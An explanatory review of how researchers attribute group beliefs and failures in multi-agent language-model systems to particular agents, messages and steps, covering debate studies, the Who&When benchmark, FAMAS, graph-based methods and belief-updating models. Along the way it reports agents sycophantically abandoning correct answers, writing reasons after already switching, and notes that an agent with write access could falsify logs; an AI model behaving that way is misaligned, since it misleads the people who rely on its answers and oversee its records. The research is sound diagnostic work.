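# Attributing Group Outcomes to Influential Agents and Views in Multi-Agent AI Systems

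## What it means to attribute a group outcome

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages while working on a task or acting in a shared environment. The group can reach a belief, decision or error that most of its members did not start with. Attributing that outcome means trying to identify which agents, messages or pieces of information produced it. Engineers need to know this to repair a failed system, and investigators need to know it to decide which agents to stop.

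*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a large language model (a program that continues a text) with modules for memory, planning and tool use. The agent runs in a loop in which it receives an observation, retrieves what is relevant from memory, reasons, picks an action, carries it out through a tool and stores the result. For attribution, it is enough to define an agent as a language model with a role, a context (the text available to it when it writes) and the ability to send and receive messages or to act. Several agents may be copies of one model with different instructions, in which case they can start out with the same mistakes.

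Qi and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by who decides what happens next. In a centralized system, an orchestrator splits up the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and collects their results. In a distributed system, the agents talk directly to one another. Hybrid systems combine a fixed plan at the top with freer exchange below. Much of the research on group belief uses debate, a peer arrangement in which each agent answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and answers again, usually for a few rounds. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran such debates among three copies of a model, and repeated the work with three small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

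Populations can be much larger than three, and their members need not share a task. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, consider fully independent agents with their own goals and describe their interaction as two repeated operations. An exchange function takes all the agents' current internal states and determines what each agent receives. Each agent then combines what it received with its own observation of the environment to form its next state. Every agent is therefore both a source and a recipient, which is why attribution is difficult. By the second round, what A receives from B already contains some of what B received from A.

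### Some terms from inside the model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token. One token goes into the text, and the process repeats.

A log probability is the logarithm of such a probability. It is zero for certainty and falls as the probability falls. A probability of 0.9 has a log probability of about −0.11, and 0.3 has about −1.20. Researchers like the measure because it registers shifts in preference too small to change the written answer. For example, Batra and colleagues subtract the log probability of the agent's previous answer from that of a disagreeing peer's answer and track how the difference changes.

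Models compute next-token probabilities in layers, and activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can record or overwrite these activations during a run.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactuals about people are mostly guesswork, but an investigator can often test one about language models by rerunning the exchange without a particular message. Because the models sample tokens randomly, two runs may differ even when the investigator changes nothing.

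### Three agents and a false claim

Agents A, B and C judge a false claim. Before they talk, A gives it a 0.9 probability of being true, B gives it 0.4 and C gives it 0.3. The mean is 0.53, and two of the three rate the claim as more likely false than true. After they read one another's messages and judge again, the mean rises to 0.74.

Because the second mean is 0.74, at least two of the three agents must now favour the false claim, so the majority has changed sides. The three probabilities add up to 2.22, and their sum could be at most 2 if only one were above one half.

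The two means are consistent with four explanations of why the group moved. The most obvious is that A influenced B and C, since the group moved towards the view that A held from the beginning. An argument in A's message may instead have persuaded them, and would have done so whoever had stated it. B may have given way to A, and C only after seeing that B had. Or B and C might have raised their estimates on a second look at the claim, even if they had read nothing from the other agents.

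### Four questions in one

"Who moved the group?" runs together at least four questions, and the answers can point to different agents.

Who influenced whom is a question about pairs of agents, a sender and a receiver. A sender's message has influence if the receiver's beliefs or actions would have been different without it. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running the receiver once with the message and once with the message deleted or its tokens shuffled, while holding the task and the earlier conversation fixed, and comparing the log probabilities of the candidate answers. In its runs with the model Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of messages corrected a receiver's answer and 1.20% introduced an error. The rest did not change whether the receiver was right, though a message may shift the log probabilities without changing the answer. Some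 methods then summarise influence as a weight for each pair of agents.

Attributing a group outcome means dividing it among the agents according to how much each contributed. An agent can influence a neighbour without affecting the outcome. If A's message raises C's confidence in a claim from 0.3 to 0.45, C still votes against it. The formal tools for dividing the outcome come from cooperative game theory. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the Shapley value, which is an agent's marginal effect averaged over all orders in which the agents could join. The averaging is useful because checking whether changing one agent would change the outcome can miss real contributions. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the standard example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six winning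 votes would change the result. If he wins 11–0, changing any one vote changes nothing, so by this test no voter contributed to the victory. The same problem arises when all the agents in a system agree, as they often do.

The third question is which agent made the run go wrong, and at which step in the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) posed this question for language-model systems. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error counterfactually, as the earliest step where correcting the action and letting the run continue from there would remove the failure. The failure may become visible much later.

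Even under this definition, two rules can identify different responsible agents from the same log. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 6. The earliest-correction rule selects step 4, because correcting that step would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. That is step 6, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. Both rules also look for a single agent and step, and Qi and colleagues criticise most existing methods for assuming one cause and one effect where real failures have several causes that interact.

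Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment causes a patient's death. If the doctor had no idea of the side effect, he is perhaps not to blame, unless he should have known. They define the degree of blame as, roughly, the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear given its information beforehand. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only rifle with live bullets, that marksman causes the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

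Other definitions give different results. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) also works from the agent's beliefs, and its single-agent definition assigns little blame to an agent that did not believe it could affect the outcome. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) defines an agent as blamable if the outcome happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. By that standard the squad as a whole is blamable, but no single marksman is, since none knew that holding his own fire would save the prisoner. These definitions do not settle moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern say that theirs leave out intentions and alternative actions, and whether a language model can be morally responsible at all is a separate question. Distinguishing influence from blame is still useful in practice. If somebody had planted a forged document in A's context, A might have swayed the whole group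 without being the one at fault.

### Outcome, unit and baseline

None of the four questions has an answer until the investigator has fixed three things.

The first is the outcome. In the example, the mean was slightly in favour of the claim at the start, while the majority was against it. An investigator who picks the mean has to explain a rise of 0.21, while one who picks the majority has to explain a reversal. The message that lifts C from 0.3 to 0.45 accounts for 0.05 of the rise in the mean but, by itself, for none of the reversal.

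An attribution also has a unit, the kind of thing that receives the credit. The unit may be an agent, a message, an activation inside a receiver, or a view, meaning a claim, argument or piece of evidence that agents can hold and pass on, whoever first stated it. Removing one unit doesn't always remove the others. Deleting agent A also deletes A's messages, but if agent C holds the same evidence, the view survives.

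Sometimes an outcome is better attributed to a group than to any one agent in it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent when we can successfully predict what it does by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. Its simplest case is a learning program with two parts. A critic learns to predict the reward for an action, and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The pair maximises the true reward although neither part does so alone, so the pursuit of that reward should be attributed to the pair.

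The baseline is the comparison case, and it is the easiest of the three to leave unstated. Batra and colleagues compared debate with two baselines. Against a simple vote on the first-round answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. The second baseline was reflection, in which the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Against reflection, Llama gained the most, because reconsidering alone had lowered its accuracy, and the gains for Qwen and Gemma were inconclusive. Which model gained most from the same debates therefore depended on the baseline. The choice of baseline matters just as much for a single message. Deleting the message removes everything about it, while shuffling its tokens removes the argument but keeps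 the vocabulary and length.

Put to the three agents, the four questions might read as follows.

| Question | Outcome | Unit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did A influence C? | C's second probability | A's message to C | C judges again without the message |
| How much did A contribute? | Rise in the group mean | Agent | The same discussion with A absent |
| Which step was decisive? | Majority for the false claim | Step in the log | The run continues from a corrected step |
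| Is A to blame? | Majority for the false claim | Agent, with what it knew | Another action open to A |

### How groups come to err

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) distinguishes agents that agreed on the wrong answer in their first, independent round from agents that converged on it during discussion. In the first case no message caused the error, so any agent identified as the persuader would be wrongly blamed. A system that stops as soon as all agents agree treats the two cases the same. On engineering questions, that rule ended debates after 1.80 rounds on average, and 17.4% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

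Conformity is a different process, in which an agent gives up a correct answer because the others hold another one. A few peers are enough to cause it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) ran groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B and varied how many peers each agent could see. On a set of hard exam questions, its measure of sycophantic conformity was 77.2% when agents saw two peers and 85.5% when they saw all nine. No version of the debate beat the 66.7% accuracy of agents that revised their answers in isolation. These results come from one small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others.

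A single speaker can also sway a group. Batra and colleagues cite Ko and colleagues (2026), who attribute a loss of accuracy under long adversarial arguments to a dominant speaker. In the example, A was alone in its view at the start, and pressure from the majority would have pushed A down towards 0.3 and 0.4. Deference to an existing majority for the claim therefore did not raise the mean.

The last process can happen without any correct agent giving way. Several agents lean towards the same mistake, and each becomes more committed to it because it reads the others' leanings as support. Meng and colleagues call this an echo chamber. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) call it collective delusion in *M3MAD-Bench*, where they sorted 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to it. In another 17, a correct answer came up in the debate but the final aggregation step missed it, which is an aggregation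 fault and little evidence about the agents' beliefs. The remaining 18 involved incorrect conformity or debates that decayed into repetition or broken formatting. I would not rely heavily on the exact split, since people assigned the labels by reading transcripts and nobody reran the debates to check them.

Other evidence points the same way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are more likely to stay wrong than to recover, while correct majorities usually survive. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that groups of different models also frequently converge on wrong answers, so mixing models does not reliably prevent this. Among groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, Batra and colleagues found that 73–83%, depending on the model, settled on the initial majority's answer, which makes a reversal like the one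 in the example less common.

### Why the final answer is not enough

All of these processes end in agreement, and so does a debate in which good evidence corrects a mistake. By the twelfth round of Batra and colleagues' longer debates, 94–99% of the groups that had begun in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents reflected alone. Because debate produces agreement so reliably, agreement is little evidence of how a group reached its answer or whether the answer is right. After three rounds of debate, the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than after reflection.

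The loss of information can be measured by how many independent voters the agents are equivalent to. For three agents, this number is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question. It is three when their errors are unrelated and one when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents reflecting alone.

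A full transcript helps with attribution, but it can mislead about why an agent changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one at that point, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 52.4% compared with 35.4%. In many cases, then, an agent writes its reasons after it has already switched, and an investigator who treats those reasons as the cause may credit the wrong argument.

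The final mean for A, B and C could also be 0.74 if all three had given the claim a probability of 0.74 from the outset. Their starting probabilities rule that out, but they don't show how much of the change in B and C came from A's standing in the group, from A's argument, or from reconsideration that B and C may have done on their own.

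## Finding the responsible agent and step from the log

An investigation usually begins with the log, since the run is over. How much an investigator can learn from the log depends on what an engineer chose to record.

### What to record

The log needs to record each message's sender, recipient, time and full text. In the three-agent example, the recipient and time could rule out one of the four explanations. If C gave its second probability before receiving B's second answer, C cannot have been following B's change of answer. A log that lists only who wrote what, in order, would not show when C received B's second answer.

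In the agent loop that Qi and colleagues describe, a false fact can enter through the observation, the retrieved text or the tool result, and stay in memory for many steps before it matters. The log therefore also needs every tool call with its arguments and result, every memory read with the text it returned, and every memory write. Without the memory entries, an agent that repeats a stored falsehood appears to have made it up.

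The log should record each tool call twice, once when the agent sends it and once when the result comes back. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a case where an agent's command takes effect in the outside world but the system never stores the result. A log of only completed calls would miss that action. Jarmak also recommends an append-only record, with any summaries kept separately, because nobody can restore an observation that a rewrite has removed. An agent that can write to the log can also falsify it, so the log should be stored where the agents cannot change it.

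Public data often omit the input each agent received. Most research on finding the responsible agent and step uses a benchmark called Who&When. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this benchmark contains what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read.

### What a complete log leaves open

A log records only one run, and Jarmak warns that it may not establish whether another run would have gone the same way. This is a serious gap for attribution, because claims about causes are counterfactual.

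The log also shows that a text reached an agent, but not whether the agent used it. In the example, B and C never reconsidered alone, so the log has no baseline for them. Failures can also arise between components. A search agent may return a correct table and a second agent may add up a column correctly, but the result can still be wrong if they interpreted the column heading differently. Jarmak notes that instrumentation can record failures within components but miss those at their boundaries.

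### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* gives the definition on which most later work relies. Agents take turns, and a run τ is a sequence of states and actions. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now take a failed run and a step t at which agent i made a mistake. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, let everything after it adjust, and call the new run τ′. Then:

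Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

A pair (i, t) with Δ(i, t) = 1 is a decisive error. If a run has several, the method should return the pair with the smallest t.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention that gives a single answer and identifies the first place where a repair would have been enough. But if correcting either step 4 or step 6 alone would have made the run succeed, the definition of Δ does not make the agent at step 4 more of a cause than the agent at step 6. The convention probably also biases the results towards planners and other agents that act early.

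The definition depends heavily on the word "mistake". Without it, nearly every failed run would have a decisive error at step 1, since the first agent could have written down the correct final answer. So somebody has to judge which actions were mistakes, and what the correct actions would have been, before applying the formula. The paper also adjusts the actions after the correction "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this repairs the later mistakes too, so almost any early mistake counts as decisive. A stricter test would let the later agents respond as they actually would, errors included.

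### Who&When

The benchmark that came with this definition contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent generated 126 of the systems, each a team built for one question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The remaining system is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files. Its 58 logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided up the logs, and each labelled the responsible agent, the step and the reason, marking any label they were unsure of. Depending on the expert, 15–30% of these first-round labels were uncertain. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, close to half an hour per log. The procedure did not include correcting a step and running the system again, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened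 if the step had been corrected.

The paper then tested whether a judge model, meaning a language model that reads the log and makes the diagnosis, could reproduce the labels. It tried three ways of prompting the judge:

- **All at once:** the judge gets the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
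- **Binary search:** the judge picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that again, until one step is left.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, averaged over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task in the prompt. GPT-4o reached 53.5% when it read the log all at once, but its step accuracy then averaged 8.7%, below the 11.6% from random guessing. It reached 14.2% when it read step by step, but then named the right agent only 32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that comparing agents requires the whole log, while models lose track of details in a long text. On Magentic-One logs of 93 steps or more, step accuracy was near zero for every prompt.

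Combining the prompts raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 7.90% to 12.28%, but used 1.7 times as many tokens. The judge first picked an agent from the whole log, then went through that agent's steps one by one. The judges also did better over many logs than on any single one. With each of the three prompts, they correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible in Magentic-One, which may be all an engineer needs to know to decide which agent to rebuild.

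### Counting actions in failed and successful runs

Programmers have long located bugs by running many tests, noting which parts of the program each test executes, and suspecting the parts that appear more often in failed tests than in passed ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts this technique, known as spectrum analysis, to agents in a method called FAMAS.

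FAMAS starts with the log of a failed run and repeats the task 20 times. Agents' outputs vary, so some of the new runs may succeed. A language model then rewrites every log, chunk by chunk, as triples of agent, action and resulting state. It groups triples that mean the same thing, so that two searches with slightly different wording count as the same action. The result is a table of how often each action occurred in each run.

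The core of the score is a standard formula from software testing:

K = ½ × [F/(F + M) + F/(F + S)]

F is the number of failed runs that contain the action, M the number of failed runs that lack it, and S the number of successful runs that contain it. The first fraction is the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the second is the share of runs containing the action that failed. If an action occurs n times in one run, that run counts as 0.9^(n − 1) instead of 1, which keeps loops from dominating the count.

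The full score is α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ), where β is the action's share of everything its agent did across all runs, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which it took that action. Ge and colleagues added β and γ because some agents act far more often than others. The factor α increases the score for repeated actions. It equals 1 plus the logarithm of n to the base 1/0.9, where n is the number of times the action occurs in the failed run under investigation.

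The table below uses invented counts for ten runs, six of which failed. It loosely follows an example from Ge and colleagues in which a web agent searched with an inaccurate description and later repeated the search. The plan and the search each make up a quarter of the actions of the agent that performed them, and the file agent acted only once across the ten runs.

| Action in the failed run | Failed runs with it (of 6) | Successful runs with it (of 4) | K | (1 + β)(1 + γ) | α | Score |
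|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator writes a plan | 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Web agent searches with an inaccurate description, twice | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 7.58 | 12.59 |
| File agent reports a missing file | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

The search correctly ranks first, but only because of α. Without that factor its score would be 1.66, the lowest of the three. A single repetition multiplies the score by more than seven, which outweighs everything else in the formula. This works when an agent keeps making an error it has not noticed. But agents also repeat an action when an earlier error keeps making it fail, and then the top-ranked action is a symptom of that earlier error.

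On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.61% of cases and the right action in 29.35%. Using K alone, without the extra factors, identified the right action in 21.20%. The full method's action accuracy was highest on the long Magentic-One logs, at 41.38%. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent re-running the task and processing the logs.

The method requires a system that will still run and a way to tell which of the new runs succeeded, which normally means knowing the correct answer. If all the new runs fail, the second fraction in K is 1 for every action, so K depends only on how common an action is. The method is also poorly suited to one-off causes, such as a forged document planted in A's context for a single run, because the new runs would not contain them.

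### Building a graph and searching it

Graph methods need only the one log. They work out which steps depend on which earlier steps, then trace the failure through those links to its source. Bakish and colleagues' Adaptive Influence Graphs are a good example because each stage is explicit.

A builder is a language model with tools for reading the log and editing a graph. It starts with an empty graph, groups steps into nodes, and gives each node a type: the task, a turn that coordinates other agents, a turn that does the work, or the final answer. Every node lists the log steps it covers. A working turn also has fields for what the agent received, what it produced, and whether it authored that output.

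The builder then draws an inheritance edge from an earlier node to a later one if the later node reused part of the earlier one's work in a way connected to the failure. The builder labels the edge with what carried over and how it went wrong later.

Next, a critic checks the graph for up to three rounds. The graph must be connected and free of loops, with one starting point and one end point, and each node must agree with the log steps it cites. A refiner makes the smallest edits that fix any problem.

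Finally, a reader picks a suspicious node and works backwards. The reader moves the blame back along an incoming edge only after checking in the raw log that the current node's output contains the error described on that edge. When no incoming edge explains the error, the reader names the responsible agent and step.

In the earlier example, an agent invents a fact at step 4 and a fact-checker lets it through at step 6. A reader who starts near the wrong answer and works backwards would follow the fact through step 6 and stop at step 4, where it has no earlier source. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the responsible step as the one where failure became inevitable, which here is step 6. Tracing a fact to its origin therefore suits the earliest-error convention, and the method would need a different stopping rule to find the step where failure became inevitable.

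Bakish and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by testing Anthropic's Opus 5 on 125 of the CaptainAgent logs, without giving it the correct answer. With the raw log, step accuracy was 46.40%. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised it to 48.80%, and a simpler graph with inheritance edges raised it to 52.00%. The adaptive graph scored slightly lower, at 50.40%, when it was pasted into a single prompt. It reached 55.20% only when the model could move around the graph and look up log entries as needed. The lowest and highest results differ by 11 logs.

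The grouping helped weaker models much more. It raised the accuracy of Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, from 20.63% to 48.41%, even though it adds no information to the log. Much of what looked like poor causal reasoning may therefore have been difficulty keeping track of position in a long text. Consistent with this, 76% of Sonnet 4's wrong answers from the raw log still named the right agent.

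### Other ways to draw and use the edges

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for an edge from one step to another. The first step must come before the second, be necessary for it, and be sufficient to cause it. A language model reads the log to judge necessity and sufficiency. DCFA uses the graph to make a first guess at the responsible step, then tests the steps around it. It writes a corrected version of the log, simulates how the run would end if only the steps up to a given point were corrected, and compares the simulated answer with the correct answer. It credits each step with the improvement from adding that step's correction to the earlier ones.

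DCFA adds the corrections in one order, from first to last, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. If two errors both need fixing, DCFA gives the credit to the later one, because nothing improves until that one is fixed too. If fixing either would be enough, the earlier one gets the credit.

DCFA also changes the definition of a decisive error for runs that no single correction can save, choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one Magentic-One log, the web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA selected step 12, on the grounds that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not been enough. The log is also consistent with the view that the assistant would have answered correctly from complete definitions, which would make step 8 the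 decisive error.

*CockpitHAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for voice assistants in cars, but also tests it on Who&When. The method links two steps in a graph when the later one mentions something the earlier one introduced, carries out its plan, uses its tool result, or was called by it. For each step under examination, four judges with different instructions receive the directly linked steps in full, steps two links away in shortened form, and more distant steps as brief summaries. The judges then vote. On the Magentic-One logs, selecting text by links instead of by position raised agent accuracy from 43.1% to 56.8%, but left step accuracy at 27.6%.

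Two further methods rely on training. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on a graph that links each step to the next, and each agent to the one that acts after it. The network handles what came before a step separately from what came after, because the first helps to show whether the step was wrong and the second shows its effects. It also combines each agent's steps into a summary of that agent, which it feeds back into the steps. ASCon found the right step 63.29% of the time on test logs from the collection it trained on, but only 20.10% of the time on Who&When, with no further training. Its predictions helped more when added to the prompt of a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy rose from 22.28% to 43.48%.

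AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to diagnose failed runs. According to Jiang and colleagues, its training labels come from replaying runs with changes and using a program to insert errors, so they are based more on actual interventions than expert labels are.

### The best results and how far they are comparable

As of August 2026, the highest accuracies reported on the CaptainAgent logs were 55.20% for the step, by Bakish and colleagues, and 86.5% for the agent, by CockpitHAT. The table gives agent accuracy first and step accuracy second, in per cent. The GPT-4o results come from the original benchmark paper, and those for Opus 5 alone and for AgenTracer come from Bakish and colleagues.

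| Method | Model | Correct answer | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | GPT-4o | Withheld | 51.1 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| All at once | Opus 5 | Withheld | 67.2 / 46.4 | 50.0 / 22.4 |
| AgenTracer | Trained Qwen3-8B | Withheld | 63.7 / 37.3 | 63.8 / 20.7 |
| FAMAS | Qwen2.5-72B | Used to sort the new runs | 55.6 / 23.8 | 62.1 / 41.4 |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Opus 5 | Withheld | 71.2 / 55.2 | 63.8 / 29.3 |
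| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1-671B | Given | – / 53.2 | – / 22.4 |
| CockpitHAT | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Unclear | 86.5 / 46.0 | 77.9 / 37.8 |

The test conditions differ between methods. DCFA uses the correct answer at several points, including when it writes the corrected log. CockpitHAT's table labels its token costs as measured with the correct answer in the prompt, but has no such label on the accuracies. It is also unclear how much the answer helps. In the original GPT-4o tests, supplying it raised the step-by-step prompt's accuracy from 15.31% to 25.51% on the CaptainAgent logs but lowered it from 8.77% to 7.02% on the Magentic-One logs. The accuracy of Bakish and colleagues' method fell from 55.20% to 52.00% when they supplied the answer, a drop of four logs that they attributed to chance.

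The choice of model affects accuracy more than many differences between methods do. With the same plain prompt, replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 raised step accuracy on the CaptainAgent logs from 13.5% to 46.4%. Adaptive Influence Graphs added another 8.8 points.

Results for a single method also vary between papers. Bakish and colleagues list 47.50% on the CaptainAgent logs for A2P, a prompting method, run with GPT-4o. In the DCFA paper, A2P scored between 12.70% and 32.54% with six other models. A lead of a few points in the table may therefore come from the set-up. There are only 58 Magentic-One logs, so chance alone can move a result on them by about 12 points in either direction.

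### One log, several causal stories

The main objection to all of these methods is that a single log can support more than one account of what caused what. Suppose C changes its estimate and then writes that A's argument convinced it. The argument may have caused the change, but agents often write their reasons after they have switched, so C may only have used it as a justification. The log would be the same either way, and a graph builder would probably draw an edge from A to C.

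Agents built on the same model make this worse. If two copies independently make the same mistake at steps 4 and 9, step 9 will appear to have inherited the mistake from step 4 because the text matches, but correcting step 4 would not change step 9. Log analysis can also miss real dependencies. CockpitHAT reports that its four signals miss those that rest on shared background knowledge, because they leave no explicit mark in the log.

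Graph methods improve on a judge's bare verdict. They break the causal explanation into separate links that cite particular steps, so a second person can dispute one link without starting over. If the log contains each agent's inputs, they can also rule out any explanation in which an agent used information it never received. Bakish and colleagues' reader also seldom relied on the graph alone; with Sonnet 4, it answered without opening any log entries in only 1.6% of cases.

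But a model still infers these links from the log. The critic can check that a graph is well formed and agrees with the text, but two graphs with different accounts of what happened could both pass. DCFA has a model judge whether one step was necessary for another, without running an experiment. Adding more edges doesn't always improve accuracy, either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced ASCon's simple links with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, step accuracy fell by more than 6 points on both coding and maths tasks.

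The benchmark cannot show which explanation is right, because its labels also come from people reading logs. A higher score means closer agreement with three experts, who were often unsure. Bakish and colleagues mention a newer benchmark, by In and colleagues (2026), that accepts several defensible attributions for one failure. It scores methods more fairly, but choosing among the attributions still requires an intervention, such as those the debugging system DoVer carries out.

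An approximate location may be enough to decide where to intervene. Adaptive Influence Graphs came within three steps of the labeled step in 84% of the CaptainAgent logs, but those logs have at most ten steps, and a window of three on either side can cover seven of them. The Magentic-One logs are a better test because they average about 52 steps. CockpitHAT came within five steps of the labeled step in 62.3% of them, which would leave an investigator with up to eleven steps to check by running the system again.

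## Estimating influence from how beliefs change

An agent can move most of the way towards a wrong answer before its written answer changes, so a log of what the agents wrote may not show the shift. An investigator can instead measure every agent's belief numerically after each round, and use a model of how agents combine their own beliefs with those of their peers to estimate who influenced whom. This does not require removing an agent or altering a message, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the model describes the way the agents update their beliefs.

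### Measuring each agent's belief

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, ended each prompt with a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability that the language model gave to each option number. This requires access to token probabilities. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had agents write down their five most likely answers with a probability for each. This works with any model, but a written probability is a self-report and may differ from the one the model computes.

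Both kinds of measurement depend on the wording. Savcisens and colleagues always listed the options in the same order and did not test whether another order would change the results. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) asked agents about each statement and its negation, because some models tend to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. They also kept the questions out of the agents' memory so that the measurement did not become part of the discussion.

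Measuring beliefs twice per round also helps. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues recorded each agent's belief first after it received its own new evidence and again after it read its neighbours' beliefs. With only the second measurement, an investigator could mistake the effect of the evidence for that of the neighbours.

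### The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models

The simplest model of belief change comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974). Each agent's next belief is a weighted average of the group's current beliefs, usually including its own. If the agents are all connected, repeated averaging normally brings them to one shared belief.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990) added a permanent pull towards the belief each agent started with, which allows a group to settle without agreeing. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply their model to language-model agents in this form:

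b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief after round t, and s_i is its belief before the discussion. The stubbornness γ_i is the weight on the starting belief in every round. The retention α_i is the share of the remaining weight that goes to the agent's belief from the previous round. The peer weights w_ij, which add up to 1, divide the rest among the peers. If every γ_i is zero, this is a DeGroot model.

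To find where the discussion ends, collect the weights in matrices. Γ has the stubbornness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H contains the weights on the previous round's beliefs, so its entry for agent i and a peer j is (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) w_ij, and its diagonal entry is (1 − γ_i) α_i. With S for the starting beliefs and B for the current ones, the update is B(t + 1) = ΓS + HB(t). Once the beliefs stop changing, B = ΓS + HB, and solving for B gives

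B = MS, where M = (I − H)⁻¹ Γ.

I is the identity matrix. If every agent is at least somewhat stubborn, the solution exists and the discussion converges to it. Row i of M gives the share of each starting belief in agent i's final belief, and these shares add up to 1. Averaging the rows gives each agent's weight in the mean final belief.

### The weights in the three-agent example

Agents A, B and C start at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Let A have a stubbornness of 0.8, and B and C 0.2 each. Nobody retains anything from the previous round, and each agent splits its peer weight equally between the other two. The final beliefs then satisfy three equations:

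a = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1b + 0.1c

b = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4a + 0.4c

c = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b

The table gives the matrix M and the solution.

| | Share from A's start | Share from B's start | Share from C's start | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.858 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.696 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.681 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.745 |

The exact average weights are 28/39, 11/78 and 11/78. With these parameters, the mean rises only to 0.64 after one exchange and reaches 0.74 at the sixth exchange. The parameters therefore fit the example only if its 0.74 came at the end of a longer discussion.

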